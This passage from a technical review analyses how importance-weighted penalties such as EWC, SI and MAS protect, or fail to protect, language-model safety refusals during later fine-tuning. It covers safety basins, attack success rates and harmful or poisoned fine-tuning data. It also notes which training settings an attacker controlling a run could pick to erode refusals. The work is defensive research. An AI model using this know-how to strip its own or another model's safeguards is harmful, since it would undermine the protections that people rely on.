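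$$\Omega_i=\frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2+\xi},\qquad \text{penalty}=c\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero, and c sets the penalty strength.

A loss with one weight shows why the division makes sense. Suppose the old loss is ½h(θ − θ*)², with curvature h, and training starts at a distance d from the minimum. By the time training reaches the minimum, the loss has fallen by ½hd². Dividing by d² gives an importance of h/2. The SI penalty has no factor of ½ in front, so with c = 1 it equals ½hδ², which is exactly the old loss. In EWC's notation the importance would have to be doubled. (Zenke and colleagues' formula for several independent weights gives h instead of h/2, but their more general formula includes the missing half.)

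When the loss isn't quadratic, SI reflects the whole descent, not just the curvature at the end. For example, if a single weight is the log-odds of the correct answer and training raises that answer's probability from 50 to 99 per cent, the loss falls by 0.683 while the weight moves by 4.60. SI then gives an importance of 0.032, whereas half the curvature at the end is 0.005. A true path integral would therefore protect this answer about six times as strongly as local curvature would.

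SI is less convenient for safety training, which starts from a pretrained model and may move many weights only slightly. With the damping constant included, the one-weight importance becomes

$$\Omega=\frac{h}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+\xi}$$

Zenke and colleagues used ξ = 0.001 on split digits and 0.1 on permuted digits. If a weight moved by 0.001 and ξ is 0.001, SI recovers about a thousandth of h/2. Raising c can restore the overall size, but the importances will still be skewed toward weights that moved during safety training and away from weights that refusals already relied on. SI also requires a record of the old training run, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. Estimating the Fisher information requires only the finished weights and some suitable examples.

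In its original tests, SI did about as well as EWC on permuted digits. Zenke and colleagues also trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and then on five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. The network with SI did better than an unprotected one on every task except the last.

Both kinds of importance respond to what a task requires. In *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ehret, Henning and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step of a sequence, to remember and reproduce binary patterns. The average empirical Fisher rose steeply with the length of the pattern, but not when blank steps lengthened the sequence without adding anything to remember. SI importances followed the same trend.

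### What mini-batch noise and Adam do to SI

The path integral assumes that SI knows the true gradient. In practice it uses the gradient from a mini-batch, which equals the true gradient g plus noise σ, and the same noisy gradient also determines the update. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of η, the expected contribution at each step is

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g+\sigma)^2\big]=\eta\,g^2+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$$

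The path integral should contain only the first term. Zenke and colleagues knew that the second term, which comes from noise, inflates the estimate, and they suggested a smaller penalty strength c to compensate. Benzing found that the second term dominates the estimate and was five to six times as large as the rest on permuted digits.

He tested the role of the bias by comparing ordinary SI with two variants. The first measured the gradient on a second, independent mini-batch, which removes the bias. The second kept only the bias, so it should have been useless according to the original explanation of SI. Ordinary SI reached 97.2 per cent on permuted digits and 74.4 per cent on the CIFAR tasks. The unbiased variant fell to 96.3 and 72.5 per cent, while the bias-only variant reached 97.2 and 75.1 per cent. SI therefore seems to work because of the bias that gradient noise introduces.

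SI is related to the Fisher information because squared gradient noise resembles the Fisher. Benzing used Adam, the optimiser from the original SI experiments. Adam keeps a running average v_i of each weight's squared gradients and divides the weight's update by √v_i. SI's sum is therefore roughly proportional to v_i/√v_i, which equals √v_i. Since v_i approximates the empirical Fisher up to a constant, SI approximates the square root of the Fisher. SI's correlation with √v_i was close to 1 on the digits and about 0.9 on the first CIFAR task, but lower on later CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty also affected the updates.

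This makes SI's importances depend on the optimiser and batch size. With plain gradient descent, the sum has no square root, but it may overemphasise large gradients from early in training. An optimiser that divided updates by v_i itself would give every weight the same importance. Larger batches reduce the noise that SI depends on. When Benzing raised the batch size from 256 to 2,048, SI's accuracy on the CIFAR tasks dropped to 70.0 per cent. A replacement that estimates √v_i directly, with a correction for large batches, reached 74.4 per cent.

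Benzing found a similar relation for memory aware synapses (MAS), a 2018 method that rates a weight by how much a small change in it changes the size of the network's output. If the output is the vector of predicted probabilities and the network is confident, MAS is roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient. When noise dominates the gradients and follows a normal distribution, that average is proportional to √F_i. In Benzing's measurements, MAS had a correlation with √F_i of about 0.9 on the digits and nearly 1 on CIFAR.

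Benzing knows of no theoretical reason for taking a square root here, and the resulting penalty no longer estimates the rise in old loss. The square root may do little harm, though. In the two-weight example, it reduces the ratio between the two importances from 100 to 10. At the same new loss of 0.02, the old loss rises by 0.27, compared with 0.16 under the Fisher-weighted penalty and 4.18 under the equal penalty. Ranking the weights correctly gives most of the benefit, which helps explain why EWC, SI and MAS performed so similarly in Benzing's tests.

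### Why well-learned examples almost vanish

All these estimates use gradients from the end of training or from the steps leading up to it, and gradients shrink as the model learns. For a classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output scores is p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the labels. Backpropagation multiplies this vector by the sensitivity of the scores to each weight. If p − y is close to zero, every weight gets a small gradient, including the weights that produce the correct answer.

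Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the correct one a probability of 1 − ε. The squared length of p − y is then 2ε², and this is the factor in the empirical Fisher. The exact version also includes the wrong answer, which has a probability of only ε but a large gradient:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 2\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\cdot 2(1-\varepsilon)^2=2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

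For small ε, the exact factor shrinks in proportion to ε and the empirical one in proportion to ε². The same rates apply when there are more than two answers.

| Probability of the correct answer | Factor in the exact Fisher | Factor in the empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.000002 |

A larger λ can make up for importances that are uniformly too small, but it can't change how much examples count relative to each other. If the scores are equally sensitive to the weights in both cases, an example whose correct label gets probability 0.999 counts about 90 times less than one at 0.9 in the exact Fisher, and 10,000 times less in the empirical one. Benzing and Chaudhry et al. both defend the empirical version as a good substitute when the model is accurate and confident. Both versions approach zero in that case, but the ratio of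 the exact Fisher to the empirical one grows without limit.

Sampling labels avoids the problem only on average. At ε = 0.001, about one draw in a thousand gives a wrong label, and these rare draws contribute nearly all of the exact value. A sample of 128 examples has an 88 per cent chance of containing no wrong labels, and the estimate is then as small as the empirical Fisher.

A firmly trained refusal may therefore receive very little protection. A developer might compute the empirical Fisher on a mixture of refusals and answers to harmless questions, like the one Alssum and colleagues used for safety training. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, which the model predicts almost with certainty, while good answers vary. The harmless answers would then contribute most of the estimated importance, and EWC could leave the weights that matter mainly for refusing almost free to change.

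Examples that the model fits badly can dominate the importance estimate. Wiest trained a small two-class network on 512 points after flipping 5 per cent of the labels, and the mislabelled points contributed 78 per cent of the total importance. In a larger test on CIFAR-100, flipping a quarter of the training labels cut the final accuracy of EWC with the empirical Fisher from 56.2 to 27.7 per cent. A safety data set with a few harmful answers marked as correct could similarly produce a penalty that mostly preserves the wrong behaviour.

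The exact Fisher correctly assigns low importance to a confident answer, because the loss is almost flat near that answer. Wiest accepts that the small contributions of such examples follow from the derivation of the penalty, but points out that later training can still make the model forget those examples. A repair therefore has to protect the behaviour using something other than the local curvature.

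### Two repairs from 2026

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* proposes a change called EWC-DR. When computing importance, EWC-DR reverses the sign of every output score before converting the scores into probabilities. A correct answer whose probability was near 1 then has a probability near 0, so its gradient is large and the weights that produced it receive a high importance. Training still uses the normal scores.

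The reversed probabilities still have to add up to 1, so nearly all of the probability moves to wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets little if the probability spreads over a hundred classes, but if there are only two answers, the wrong one gets almost everything, and its weights receive as much importance as those of the right one. In a language model, most of the probability would go to the tokens the model had rated least likely, which seems a strange basis for deciding which weights to protect.

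The gains in image classification were nevertheless large. Networks were trained from scratch on successive groups of classes, with no stored examples, and then tested on all the classes together. The table gives final accuracy for two setups. In the first, the initial task contained half the classes and ten more groups followed. In the second, the classes were split into ten equal tasks.

| Data set | Large first task: EWC → EWC-DR (%) | Ten equal tasks: EWC → EWC-DR (%) |
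|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11.5 → 44.9 | 10.6 → 29.4 |
| ImageNet-Subset | 5.8 → 58.9 | 10.6 → 35.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7.0 → 31.4 | 11.4 → 21.5 |

EWC's scores with ten equal tasks are roughly what a network would get by remembering only the last one. The larger gains in the first column may come partly from protecting the first half of the classes so strongly that the network learns little afterwards. That wouldn't explain the results on four tasks that combine images and text, where average final accuracy rose from 43.0 to 52.6 per cent and the network learned each new task about as well as before. The image experiments also build on PyCIL, whose EWC code, according to van de Ven, uses the batched approximation, so some of the improvement may be over a weak version of EWC.

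Wiest tested EWC-DR on pretrained models and found less benefit. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of objects, EWC-DR scored 56.9 per cent and EWC scored 59.8 per cent. On TRACE, a sequence of language tasks, both scored 59.7 per cent.

His own repair, improved EWC, divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient:

$$M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\frac{g_n\,g_n^\top}{\|p_n-y_n\|^2+\tau}$$

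Here g_n is the loss gradient on example n, and the penalty keeps only the diagonal of M. The division cancels the factor of ε², leaving the sensitivity of the model's outputs to its weights. Wiest derives the penalty by penalising how far an old output moves from the set of outputs with the same loss, instead of how much the loss changes. This works for any differentiable loss, while EWC-DR works only for classification.

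The constant τ keeps the fraction stable when the output gradient is nearly zero, but it also brings back some of the underweighting of confident examples. Wiest sets τ to one hundredth of the median squared output gradient. Suppose there are two possible answers, the median example has a probability of 0.9, and a refusal has a probability of 0.999. If both outputs are equally sensitive to the weights, the refusal counts about 1 per cent as much as the median example. This is a hundred times more than under the empirical Fisher, but still far from equal.

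In his most careful comparison, Wiest chose the penalty strength on validation data and used the test data only once. He used LoRA to train a pretrained image model on 200 classes from ImageNet-R in ten groups, and repeated the experiment with ten class orders. Improved EWC scored 66.2 per cent, 2.0 points more than EWC with the empirical Fisher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1 points). EWC with sampled labels scored 64.8 per cent. MAS scored only 46.0 per cent, although it had closely matched EWC in Benzing's small networks. For every Fisher-based method, the chosen penalty strength was the largest one tried, so a wider search might have changed the gaps between them.

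Improved EWC did not improve the results on language tasks. Wiest trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on three TRACE tasks in every order. Improved EWC finished at 56.9 per cent, EWC at 57.0 and training with no penalty at 57.0, while training on all the tasks together reached 63.9. The ordinary EWC penalty had almost no effect, so a better importance estimate could hardly show an advantage here. In earlier experiments, Wiest had found a three-point gain on TRACE for a variant of improved EWC that favours examples with unusual gradients. But he had tuned those runs on the same scores he reported, and the gain disappeared in the stricter comparison.

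Neither paper tests a new task meant to reverse something the model has learned. In the new tasks, the model has to recognise more objects or answer different kinds of question, which doesn't contradict the old tasks. Wiest's flipped labels come closest, but they are random errors in the training data.

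## What goes wrong when the weights move far

Finally, the derivation assumes that the displacement δ is small. Even if safety training ended exactly at a minimum and a developer could store the whole Hessian, the penalty would match the old loss only near the anchor weights. This region is smaller when the curvature changes faster as the weights move.

### Curvature measured at one point

The exact rise in the old loss between θ* and θ* + δ depends on the curvature all along the line joining them:

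$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*+\delta)-L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*)=g^\top\delta+\int_0^1(1-s)\,\delta^\top H(\theta^*+s\delta)\,\delta\;ds$$

Here s runs from 0 at the anchor to 1 at the new weights. The quadratic approximation uses H(θ*) for the whole line, which is exact only if the curvature is constant. If the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, the error satisfies

$$|r(\delta)|\le\tfrac{\rho}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3$$

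Near the anchor, doubling the distance from it therefore usually quadruples the quadratic term and multiplies the error by eight. The bound is of little use over longer distances because ρ is unknown for a large language model.

Replacing H with the Fisher information doesn't help, because EWC computes F only at θ*. If two models had identical importances there, EWC would penalize the same weight change equally in both, even if one kept its refusals far from θ* and the other lost them nearby.

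### A confident refusal that reverses

The one-weight model from earlier, in which w is the log-odds of refusal and p is its probability, shows roughly how large the error is. Suppose safety training ends at w = 6, where the model refuses 99.75 per cent of the time, and later training lowers w to −6.

The exact Fisher information at the anchor is p(1 − p), or about 0.0025. The empirical Fisher, computed with "refuse" as the label, is (1 − p)², or about 0.000006. The table compares the true rise in loss with the two penalties at λ = 1.

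| w after training | Probability of refusal (%) | True rise in loss | Exact Fisher penalty | Empirical Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.691 | 0.044 | 0.00011 |
| −2 | 11.9 | 2.124 | 0.079 | 0.00020 |
| −6 | 0.2 | 6.000 | 0.178 | 0.00044 |

By the end, the exact Fisher penalty is too small by a factor of 34 and the empirical one by a factor of more than 13,000. This is partly because confident answers receive low importance. But F and H are equal in this model, so measuring the curvature at the anchor more accurately would not close the gap. The linear term would add only 0.03. Most of the damage happens around w = 0, where the curvature is 0.25, about a hundred times its value at the anchor.

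Raising λ to 34 makes the exact Fisher penalty correct at w = −6, but the penalty then overstates the damage at w = 4 by a factor of more than ten. Adding terms to the Taylor series doesn't fix the prediction at w = −6 either, because the series diverges that far from the expansion point. The predicted damage there is 3.0 with terms through fourth order, 8.0 through fifth and 17.4 through sixth.

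The approximation can also overestimate the rise in loss. A model that starts undecided, at w = 0, is at the point of highest curvature. If w falls by 12, the linear and quadratic terms together give a predicted rise of 24, but the true rise is 11.3. The penalty is much too weak specifically for confident refusals, because their loss curve is flat at the anchor and steep further away. A real refusal depends on many weights, but its opening word also has log-odds, which a successful attack often has to move from strongly positive to negative.

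### Small steps in the same direction

Training covers this distance in many small updates, and keeping each one small doesn't keep the total small. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an exact decomposition of the quadratic for a run of T updates d₀, d₁ and so on, which add up to δ:

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta=\sum_{t}\tfrac12\,d_t^\top F\,d_t+\sum_{s<t}d_t^\top F\,d_s$$

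The first sum contains the quadratic term for each update on its own. The second contains an interaction for every pair of updates, which is large when the two point the same way. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, each with a quadratic term of 0.000001. The total is 0.001 if the interactions cancel out and 1.0 if all the updates are identical. The decomposition holds for any optimiser, but it uses F at the starting weights, so it describes how the quadratic accumulates and leaves out the remainder.

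### How harmless training can drift into sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues argue that training can start in a safe direction and then curve towards a dangerous one. They therefore think it is false reassurance that, in a model with billions of weights, an update for an unrelated task should be almost orthogonal to any small set of directions that matter for safety. For example, if 1,000 of seven billion directions are sensitive, a random movement has only about one seven-millionth of its squared length in them.

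Let v be the gradient of the new loss at the anchor and A its Hessian there. Let P be the projection onto the d directions in which F has its largest eigenvalues. Springer and colleagues' "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d leading eigenvalues of F are all large, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. Initial orthogonality: the new gradient hardly overlaps with the sensitive directions, so ‖Pv‖ ≤ ε for some small ε.
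3. Curvature coupling: the bending of the path has a component in the sensitive directions, so ‖F^(1/2)PAv‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The theorems treat training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After a short time t, the displacement is

$$\delta(t)=-t\,v+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,A\,v+O(t^3)$$

The first term causes little movement in the sensitive directions because the initial update is nearly orthogonal to them. The second term does move the weights in those directions, by an amount that grows with t². The old loss grows with the square of that movement, so it increases by about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the increase by sixteen, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden failure.

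A model with two weights, x and y, is enough to show the effect. Let the old loss be 5x², so that only x matters for safety, and let the new loss be −y + 0.2xy. At the anchor, where both weights are zero, the new loss has no slope in x, so training at first moves only y. But as y grows, the slope in x becomes 0.2y, and training moves x too. After time t, y is about t and x is about −0.1t², so the old loss has risen by about 0.05t⁴, which is 0.05 at t = 1 and 0.8 at t = 2.

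The damage happens faster if the new gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start. Movement in those directions then grows with t, and the loss grows with t². Springer and colleagues treat this as the simpler case and spend little time on it, but fine-tuning on harmful answers is probably an example, since it acts directly on the probability of refusing. For models trained with a least-squares loss, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a related lower bound on the unintended side effects of fine-tuning on a few examples. The bound depends on how much the directions that change the outputs on those examples overlap with the directions that change other outputs.

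### How much the theorems prove

The evidence for the three conditions is uneven. To check the first, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe responses, compressed them with a random projection and found that the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix fell off sharply. Some drop-off was guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, but the steep fall among the largest ones is evidence for the condition. They didn't measure the curvature coupling γ, saying that the second-order calculation would take a prohibitive amount of computation. That may be too pessimistic, since a standard technique computes the product Av without forming A, using a few times the computation of an ordinary gradient.

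The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. It approximates the safety loss by the same local quadratic that EWC uses, then subtracts an error of order t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can be larger than the fourth-power effect. The gap may be repairable, because if the old outputs are completely insensitive to movement along v, the cubic term in that direction vanishes too. But the published argument doesn't use this fact, so it is safer to treat the fourth power as a plausible rate than as an established one.

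The first version of the paper calls the loss of alignment under these conditions "structurally inevitable". A later abstract by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Springer, restates the theory more carefully, although its title, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, describes a different subject. The abstract keeps the fourth-power result for gradient flow, calls the three properties sufficient conditions for degradation, and concludes only that static first-order protection "can fail". This narrower version fits the mathematics better, because the theorems do not establish how often real fine-tuning meets the conditions.

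Defences that rely on a single measurement at the start are the most clearly vulnerable. A provider might accept a data set because its gradient doesn't overlap with the sensitive directions, and the two-weight example would pass that check. Springer and colleagues also criticise methods that project every update away from a fixed sensitive subspace, because the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. Such a projection would work perfectly in the two-weight example, since it would hold x at zero. The concern about rotation is reasonable, but in their theorems rotation is a correction that weakens the guaranteed drift, and they don't prove that it causes harm.

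This argument is weaker against a penalty that applies throughout training, because the theorems assume training without one. In the two-weight example, adding the EWC penalty pulls x back as soon as it begins to drift. With λ = 1, x reaches only about −0.04 at t = 2, and the old loss rises by 0.007 instead of 0.8. Curved paths are therefore not a serious problem for EWC while the quadratic is accurate. Once the sensitive directions have changed, EWC has the same weakness as fixed projections, since it also uses importances measured at the anchor.

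### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how far the weights of four chat models with seven or eight billion weights could move before the models stopped refusing. They added random changes of increasing size, scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and tested the models on 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. Attack success rate (ASR) stayed near its original level within a region around the anchor, which they call a "safety basin", and rose sharply outside it. By contrast, scores on mathematics, history and policy questions declined gradually from the start. The models still wrote fluent text where ASR was high, so broken language alone doesn't explain the lost refusals.

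Such a sharp edge can appear even when the loss changes smoothly. Peng and colleagues generated responses deterministically, so the model always gave its most probable continuation. In the one-weight model, a deterministic refusal survives until w reaches 0 and then disappears all at once. By then the true loss has risen smoothly by 0.69, while the exact Fisher penalty has risen by only 0.044. A model can therefore pass every refusal test even when it is close to failing.

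Peng and colleagues also followed the weights during fine-tuning. Training LLaMA2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five passes moved the weights out of the basin, and the attack success rate (ASR) on all 520 AdvBench requests rose to 95.4 per cent. Adding 100 safe examples kept the weights inside the basin even after ten passes, and ASR was 0.2 per cent.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can shrink the basin as well as move the model towards its edge. Bach and colleagues measured the basin with a score devised by Peng and colleagues, which is the share of harmful requests that fail, averaged over many random changes to the weights. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the score was 78.5 before fine-tuning and 57.0 after training on 3,000 random examples from Dolly. It fell to 48.8 when they chose the examples with the largest gradients, but only to 65.5 with medium-sized ones. After one round of harmless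 fine-tuning, a model's weights may therefore have less room to move safely in the next, even if its ASR still looks acceptable.

### Why random changes are a poor guide

Random changes to the weights can be very large and still do little harm. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. With seven billion weights, noise of this size moves them a Euclidean distance of about 250, yet the average safety score on AdvBench stayed at 0.9 or above.

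The paper uses this result to derive a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning, as a function of distance. Such guarantees have to cover the worst direction, which makes them far weaker than the noise test suggests. For any score between 0 and 1, a standard bound for Gaussian noise gives

$$\text{average score after a shift of }\delta\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{0.003}\right)$$

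where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the average is over the same noise. The right-hand side falls to 0.5 when the shift is only about 0.004 long. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow the worst possible direction, so the safe distance for a given task could be anywhere between these two figures, and the size of the noise alone can't settle it.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares random directions in weight space with an alignment direction and harmful directions. The alignment direction is the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of the same model without safety training. The harmful directions come from fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples. The model remained safe over a long distance along the alignment direction but quickly lost its safety along a harmful one. Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same asymmetry.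 The paper calls the safe region a "narrow safety basin".

Their explanation is less convincing than their measurements. They argue that movement orthogonal to the alignment direction destroys safety, because the harmful directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0006 with it. But random directions had a similarity of 0.0085, which is an angle of 89.5 degrees. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly orthogonal to a given line, including the random changes that Peng and colleagues found to be safe over a fair distance. The harmful directions must therefore share some property other than their angle to the alignment direction.

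Limiting movement helped in tests by Yang and colleagues, who penalised the part of each LoRA update that lay outside the alignment direction while training Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles. With a tenth of the data poisoned, 4.0 per cent of answers were unsafe, compared with 17.6 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the news task was the same. With a fifth poisoned, 6.0 per cent were unsafe, compared with 46.8 per cent. The penalty isn't weighted by Fisher information and isn't presented as an approximation of the safety loss.

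Other work also suggests that distance alone is a weak predictor. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that models can move similar distances and end up with very different general abilities, though it doesn't test refusals. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that models drift back during harmless fine-tuning along a persistent direction set early in training. Direct evidence for a common direction is still modest. Bach and colleagues compared the gradients of individual examples with the direction from the aligned model back to the pretrained one, looking only at the weights that alignment had changed most. In the last layer, larger gradients pointed somewhat more towards the pretrained model, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but the middle layers showed no effect.

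Some evidence suggests that the loss landscape changes less than these results might imply. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, whichever fine-tuning method is used. Sensitive directions measured at the anchor could therefore remain useful for longer than the worst-case bound allows. However, the quadratic approximation can still fail when the landscape stays fixed. In the one-weight model, the loss curve never changes, and moving along it is enough to lose the refusal.

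### Gentler training on harmless data

If moving the weights far causes the damage, training that moves them less should reduce it. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested this by fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update, and trained for longer when the settings slowed learning. They also tried weight averaging, which blends the weights from each step into a running average that starts at the original model. The table gives ASR, measured by searching for refusal phrases, and a usefulness score out of 10.

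| Fine-tuning data | Training | ASR (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default settings | 15.96 | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Tuned settings | 4.62 | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.70 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Default settings | 18.46 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Tuned settings | 8.08 | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.08 | 5.38 |

Much of the harm from these two data sets could therefore have been avoided without safety examples and with little or no loss of usefulness. Weight averaging had an even larger effect on two smaller models trained on Dolly. With averaging, ASR on AdvBench was 3.1 rather than 63.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and 1.5 rather than 49.0 per cent for Phi-3. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports similar evidence from training on harmless examples selected for their tendency to damage safety. Harmfulness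 rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005, and the paper recommends a lower rate as a simple mitigation.

Kim and colleagues found that models that had moved further from their original weights tended to have a higher ASR. They also added noise directly to the weights and found that refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of about 0.004, while usefulness declined slowly. That is close to the noise level that Qwen2.5-7B withstood, although the two models may not be comparable.

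Some of their results fit this explanation less well. A quadratic penalty applied equally to all weight changes lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on Dolly only from 15.96 to 14.42 per cent and made no difference on Alpaca, while reducing usefulness on both. The penalty may have been too weak or restrained the wrong directions. Limiting the size of individual gradients (gradient clipping) lowered ASR on Dolly only to 9.62 per cent, and Bach and colleagues also consider clipping insufficient. The data matter independently of the settings too, since training on 15,000 examples from a third instruction set, ORCA, left ASR at zero.

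It isn't clear why weight averaging worked so well. In Kim and colleagues' formula, each update multiplies the old average by η and adds 1 − η times the current weights. In one comparison, they obtained the 2.70 per cent result with η = 0.25. After ten updates, the original model's direct share of the average would be less than one part in a million, and the average should hardly differ from the latest weights. Either the procedure in the experiments kept the weights closer to the original model than the formula does, or something other than retaining the old weights explains the result.

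Gentler training did not protect against every attack either. On a harder set of requests disguised to get past refusals, the attack success rate after weight averaging was still 37 per cent for the Llama model and 71 per cent for the Qwen model. The comparison includes no scores for the original models, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of these successful attacks.

Kim and colleagues also tried ten examples written to turn the model into an absolutely obedient assistant, with no openly harmful content. ASR was 45.77 per cent with default settings and zero with either tuned settings or weight averaging. The result is encouraging for a provider who sets the learning rate, but an attacker who controls the run can choose the more damaging settings. Harmful training answers are harder to defend against, even at gentle settings. In the one-weight model, learning to comply more often than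 not requires moving w at least 6 from the anchor, whatever the learning rate.

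## Why weights rated unimportant can still matter

EWC allows the largest changes to the weights with the smallest Fisher information, so it depends heavily on those low estimates being right. If it underestimates a weight's importance, the weight can move far enough to ruin performance on the old task while the penalty stays close to zero. Overestimating importance is less harmful because it only slows learning of the new task.

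### Noise in the weights of a game player

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their importance estimates on agents trained to play a single Atari game. They added three kinds of Gaussian noise to an agent's weights and recorded how the score changed as the noise grew. Uniform noise affected all weights equally. Inverse-Fisher noise gave each weight a variance proportional to 1/(F_i + κ), with κ a constant, to imitate the changes that EWC allows. Null-space noise affected only the weights that had no influence on the output according to the Fisher, so it should not have changed the score. Each score came from ten full games, with new noise at every time step.

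The agent tolerated inverse-Fisher noise better than uniform noise, so the importance estimates contained useful information. But null-space noise lowered the score as much as inverse-Fisher noise did. Kirkpatrick and colleagues published the curves for Breakout and reported the same pattern for the other games. They concluded that they had been overconfident about certain parameters being unimportant, and thought this was probably the method's chief limitation.

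Inverse-Fisher noise and null-space noise did equal harm. This is less surprising if many weights have importances far below κ, because inverse-Fisher noise then falls mostly on the same weights as null-space noise. The more surprising result is that null-space noise did any harm.

The off-diagonal entries that EWC discards can't explain it. If the noise is independent across weights, with variance s² in each, the average value of the full quadratic is

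$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta\right]=\tfrac{s^2}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}$$

which contains only diagonal entries. For a weight with zero importance, the off-diagonal entries are zero anyway, because a positive semi-definite matrix satisfies |F_ij| ≤ √(F_ii F_jj). The full Fisher would therefore have made the same wrong prediction. Either the importances themselves were inaccurate, perhaps because they came from a limited sample of play or because confident outputs produce tiny gradients, or the damage came from effects that the Fisher at the anchor doesn't capture.

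The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also provides little evidence about fine-tuning, which produces one lasting shift in the weights, in a direction determined by the training data. A network might play well under noise that changes at every step but fail under a constant shift of the same size, or the reverse.

### Weights that act through their sum

Independent noise hides the effect of correlations, but training can bring it out. Suppose n weights affect the output only through their sum, the correct output is zero, and the old loss is half the squared error. Each weight on its own then has a curvature of 1. If all of them move by d,

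$$\text{true rise}=\tfrac12(nd)^2=\tfrac12n^2d^2,\qquad \text{diagonal estimate}=\tfrac12nd^2$$

When n weights all move by the same amount in the same direction, the diagonal estimate is too small by a factor of n. If 100 weights each move up by 0.1, the loss rises by 50, but the estimate is 0.5. If half of them move up and half move down, the sum of the weights stays the same and the loss doesn't rise, but the estimate is still 0.5. Multiplying λ by 100 would correct the estimate in the first case but raise it to 50 in the second, where the loss doesn't change.

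Gradient descent can easily move the weights in the direction that the diagonal estimate penalizes too little. If the new task depends on the same sum, every weight has the same gradient, so they all move together. A factor of n is the worst case, because a diagonal estimate can't understate the quadratic for n weights by more than that.

In at least one kind of network, correlations dominate the Fisher information. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator small enough for them to store its entire empirical Fisher. They measured the size of the off-diagonal entries, which the diagonal approximation discards, relative to the whole matrix (in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries). This relative error was close to 1.0 at every noise level they tested, and it is 0.995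 in the example with 100 weights. It doesn't measure how much forgetting the diagonal approximation causes, since the discarded entries include those that would have lowered the penalty on harmless changes.

### Weights that matter only together

A weight can also have zero importance because its effect depends on another weight. Let the output be uv and the correct output zero, with u = v = 0 at the anchor and half the squared error as the loss. The derivatives of the output with respect to u and v are v and u, which are both zero at the anchor. The Fisher matrix and the Hessian are therefore both zero. Moving either weight alone to 2 leaves the loss at zero, but moving both to 2 makes the output 4 and the loss 8.

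The old loss here is ½u²v², which is fourth-order, so no quadratic approximation measured at the anchor can capture it. Adding independent noise with variance s² to each weight raises this loss by ½s⁴ on average. Interactions like this could explain some of the harm in the Breakout test, though nobody has shown that they do.

SI can detect part of the effect if it records a training run that started elsewhere. If u and v both start at 1 and training brings them close to zero, SI gives each an importance of about ¼. With c = 1, the penalty for moving both weights to 2 is then 2. That is better than no penalty, but SI also adds a penalty of 1 for moving just one of them to 2, which is harmless.

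Neural networks contain many such products, because a hidden unit affects the output through its incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weights. If the unit outputs zero on every old example, both sets of weights can have zero importance, even though the unit could have a large effect once later training activates it.

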